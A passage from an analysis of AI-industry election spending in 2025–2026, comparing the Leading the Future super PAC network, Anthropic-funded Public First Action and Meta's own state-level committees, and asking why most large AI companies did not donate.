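Most of the network's other donors are unknown. In the same quarter, Jobs and Democracy received $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC and nearly $10 million from Public First Action, a non-profit that does not name its donors. Carson has said they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

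Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If the group's total is right, other donors must have supplied at least $60 million, but the public can't check that total or Leading the Future's $125 million. At the end of June, the three allied super PACs had only about $2.1 million in cash between them, compared with $31.5 million in Leading the Future's lead committee.

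If only the super PACs are compared, Leading the Future is more open about its donors than the rival network, which campaigns for more transparency. Nearly all of the outside money in Leading the Future's super PACs comes from named people or companies, while much of the money in the rival super PACs can be traced only to a non-profit.

Transformer suggested that the group might turn out to be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections, but that did not happen in its most important race. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores in New York. Leading the Future's side spent about $8.2 million of that and the side supporting Bores spent about $13.1 million, but he lost.

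Anthropic has a commercial interest in this fight, since Leading the Future's two largest donors are an investor in OpenAI and OpenAI's president. It replies that the policies it supports would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, and that smaller developers should be exempt. The policies it lists fit both claims. But a company can benefit from rules it already meets if its rivals don't meet them. Anthropic's gift, like Andreessen Horowitz's, could reflect either principle or self-interest.

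### Meta's own super PACs

Meta's first super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, became public on the same day in August 2025 as Leading the Future. Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, calls Leading the Future "fairly traditional" and Meta's committee "far more unusual", because Meta had quietly registered it to work only in California.

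Meta's argument was very similar to the one in Leading the Future's launch announcement. A spokesperson said California's approach to regulation "could stifle innovation, block AI progress", according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

A second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, followed in September to work on state elections elsewhere. Brian Baker, its leader, is a Republican strategist whom Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired before the 2024 election to improve his relations with the party. Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic firm, helps manage the committee. Quartz (2025) reported that Baker said the group wanted state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries".

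Meta added two more committees in early 2026, one for each party. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes all four.

| Super PAC | Purpose | Received from Meta | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California elections | $20 million | $3 million |
| American Technology Excellence Project | State elections, both parties | $45 million | $22 million |
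| Forge the Future Project | Republicans in state elections | Probably through the Project above | – |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats in state elections | Probably through the Project above | – |

The first two committees account for the full $65 million, so the two newer ones probably got their money from the American Technology Excellence Project. According to *California*, a page in ProPublica's database of political organisations, the project made two payments of $2 million on 17 February 2026, the week Meta's campaign spending began.

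The committees concentrated on states that were considering AI laws or a halt to data centre construction. In Texas, where Meta is building three data centres, they supported Republicans. One Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on state-level races there by April, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois, the committees spent money on at least four state legislative races. In California, Meta's committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

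Meta's work in the states complements Leading the Future's. If a friendlier Congress passed a federal law overriding state AI rules, Meta would benefit without having paid for Leading the Future's campaign. It would still have allies in state legislatures if Congress did nothing and left the rules to the states.

The American Technology Excellence Project reported that Meta gave it $45 million on 24 September 2025, twelve days after the Brockmans gave their $25 million. Meta's gift was larger than any single donor's total to Leading the Future that year. The gift does not appear in the FEC's records because the group reports to the Internal Revenue Service as a "527", a tax-exempt group that exists to influence elections.

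The American Technology Excellence Project refunded Meta $22 million in July and August 2026, and the California committee refunded another $3 million in August, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which cites the New York Times. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. They reduced Meta's net spending to $40 million, the same amount Anthropic gave.

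Even so, this was far more than Meta usually spends on elections. Its traditional political action committee, which makes limited donations directly to politicians, gave $663,200 to current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc.* The original $65 million was about 98 times as much.

### The other absent companies

OpenAI denies giving to super PACs, and Gizmodo reports that it has no employee-funded committee like Meta's. Its public policy page lists direct lobbying and membership of other organisations among its ways of influencing policy. OpenAI may still be more closely connected to Leading the Future, through Chris Lehane, than its public statements suggest. People in AI policy circles believe that he chose Josh Vlasto to help lead the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading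 the Future*, but their belief is weak evidence that he did.

Google gave about $1 million to 527 groups over two years, according to ProPublica. That is ten times what Perplexity gave Leading the Future, but very little for a company of Google's size. Google, Meta and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also gave to President Trump's $600 million White House ballroom, with Meta contributing $5 million. These gifts suggest that the companies saw other ways to build good relations with the government, though they are not election spending and don't show whether the companies supported Leading the Future. A company that wanted the president's goodwill had a reason to avoid the super PAC, because its launch had annoyed his administration.

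It is less clear where Microsoft, Amazon and xAI stand. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, already has his own super PAC, America PAC. Microsoft and Amazon have as much at stake in AI law as most of the companies above, but we can't tell from their absence in Leading the Future's reports whether they disliked the group, were happy to let others pay, or helped it in some other way.

### Why cryptocurrency companies gave and AI companies mostly didn't

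Leading the Future copied Fairshake's plan, but an investment firm and a married couple paid for nearly all of it. Cryptocurrency companies paid for most of Fairshake. Coinbase, an exchange, and Ripple, a payments company, each gave it tens of millions of dollars in their own names, alongside Andreessen Horowitz.

The crypto companies had a more urgent problem than the AI companies, and they agreed on the solution. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had sued Coinbase and Ripple, and a court could have ruled much of their business illegal. They needed Congress to change the law, and almost any crypto company would have gained from the same change. No American regulator threatened Google or Microsoft in this way over AI, and AI companies don't agree on what the law should say.

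Disagreement over policy explains Anthropic's absence well, since the company was unlikely to fund a group that opposed the laws it wanted. It does little to explain Meta's, because Meta's public arguments resemble Leading the Future's. OpenAI's position has moved away from the group's, but mostly after 2025, the year the large gifts arrived.

Meta's choice has more to do with control. Through its own committees, it could choose the candidates, advertisements and states, and it got $25 million back when its plans changed. Perplexity or Andreessen Horowitz could ask Leading the Future for a refund but could not force it to give one. Lehane also cited control as OpenAI's reason for not contributing to outside groups, so at least one company directly supports this explanation.

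Reputation probably matters more to AI companies than it did to Coinbase. Coinbase's customers are likely to approve of lobbying for crypto, while Google and Microsoft sell to almost everybody. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". By late October 2026, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which suggests that they had noticed the public's opposition.

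But much of this backlash came after August 2025, when companies were deciding whether to join Leading the Future. Meta also opened a super PAC with its own name in the title, despite the risk to its reputation. Concern about reputation better explains why donors pulled back in 2026 than why so few companies gave in the first place.

The ban on contributions by federal contractors, which Transformer raised with Anthropic, could help explain why some companies are not on the list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud computing to federal agencies. The ban covers contributions to super PACs that work on federal elections, but not state elections, where Meta spent its money, or personal gifts by a contractor's executives. The records are largely consistent with this, since individuals such as Brockman and Amodei gave to super PACs while their companies did not. However, no company appears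 to have cited the ban, and whether it applies depends on which part of a company holds the contract and when.

A large company also needs a super PAC less than a donor who wants to change Congress from outside, because it already employs lobbyists, belongs to trade associations and can meet most politicians it wants to. Like OpenAI's other investors, it may also be content to let Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans pay, and it avoids bad publicity by not donating. This may be enough to explain the absence of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but it is a guess about their reasoning and would fit any company that didn't donate.

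### Gifts that would not appear in the reports

These explanations apply only if the absent companies gave nothing, and the filings can't prove that. Any of the eight companies could have given money to Build American AI without appearing in an FEC report.

The public knows about Anthropic's $40 million in gifts because the company announced them. Otherwise, the allied super PACs' reports would have listed only Public First Action as a donor, and outsiders could not have seen where the non-profit's money came from. A company that wanted to help Leading the Future could likewise have given $20 million to Build American AI without announcing it.

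Federal contractors can't legally give to a federal super PAC, but they may still be able to give to a non-profit for its work on public education. The ban could therefore shift corporate money from the committees that name their donors to the non-profit, which doesn't.

There is no evidence that any of the eight did this, and OpenAI has denied giving to such groups. A large gift would also be hard to keep secret from employees, who have talked to reporters about political money. The safest conclusion is that none of these companies has given to Leading the Future's super PACs in its own name. It remains unclear whether they support the network, particularly in the case of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

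### One "Big AI" or several

The Campaign Legal Center uses the term "Big AI" for the small group it accuses of buying influence. It puts the group's giving at over $180 million, a total that combines OpenAI and Anthropic with individuals including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It describes this giving as "an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies".

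Three sets of gifts on the public record happen to add up to almost exactly this amount.

| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Named outside donors | Leading the Future's super PACs | $75.85 million |
| Meta | Its own super PACs | $65 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Total | | $180.85 million |

The Center may have reached its total differently, since its earlier complaint counted some of Andreessen Horowitz's money twice. But if this breakdown is right, the total includes no gift from OpenAI, so it would not contradict the company's denial. It would also include $25 million that Meta took back before the Center published its report on 29 September. The refunds did not become widely known until October.

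Anthropic's $40 million doesn't fit the Center's description well. Anthropic forbade its use in elections, so it can't be a direct part of an effort to elect anyone, and it went to an organisation that exists to oppose Leading the Future. The combined total for both sides measures how much AI money entered politics, but not how much went towards any one policy. In the breakdown above, 22% of that total paid for arguments against the network that received the largest share.

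Meta and Leading the Future resemble a single bloc. Both want light regulation and work in both parties, and their efforts in Congress and the states support each other. But Meta chose to spend its money separately. The two have different donors, staff and committees, and no public evidence shows that they coordinate.

The Center's main concern, that a few rich donors drown out everyone else, still holds after these corrections, because it can happen even when the donors disagree. In the Bores race, two networks that wanted different AI laws spent $21.3 million to sway voters in one congressional district. Both networks depended heavily on people who had made their money in AI, and residents without that kind of wealth had little chance of being heard over either.
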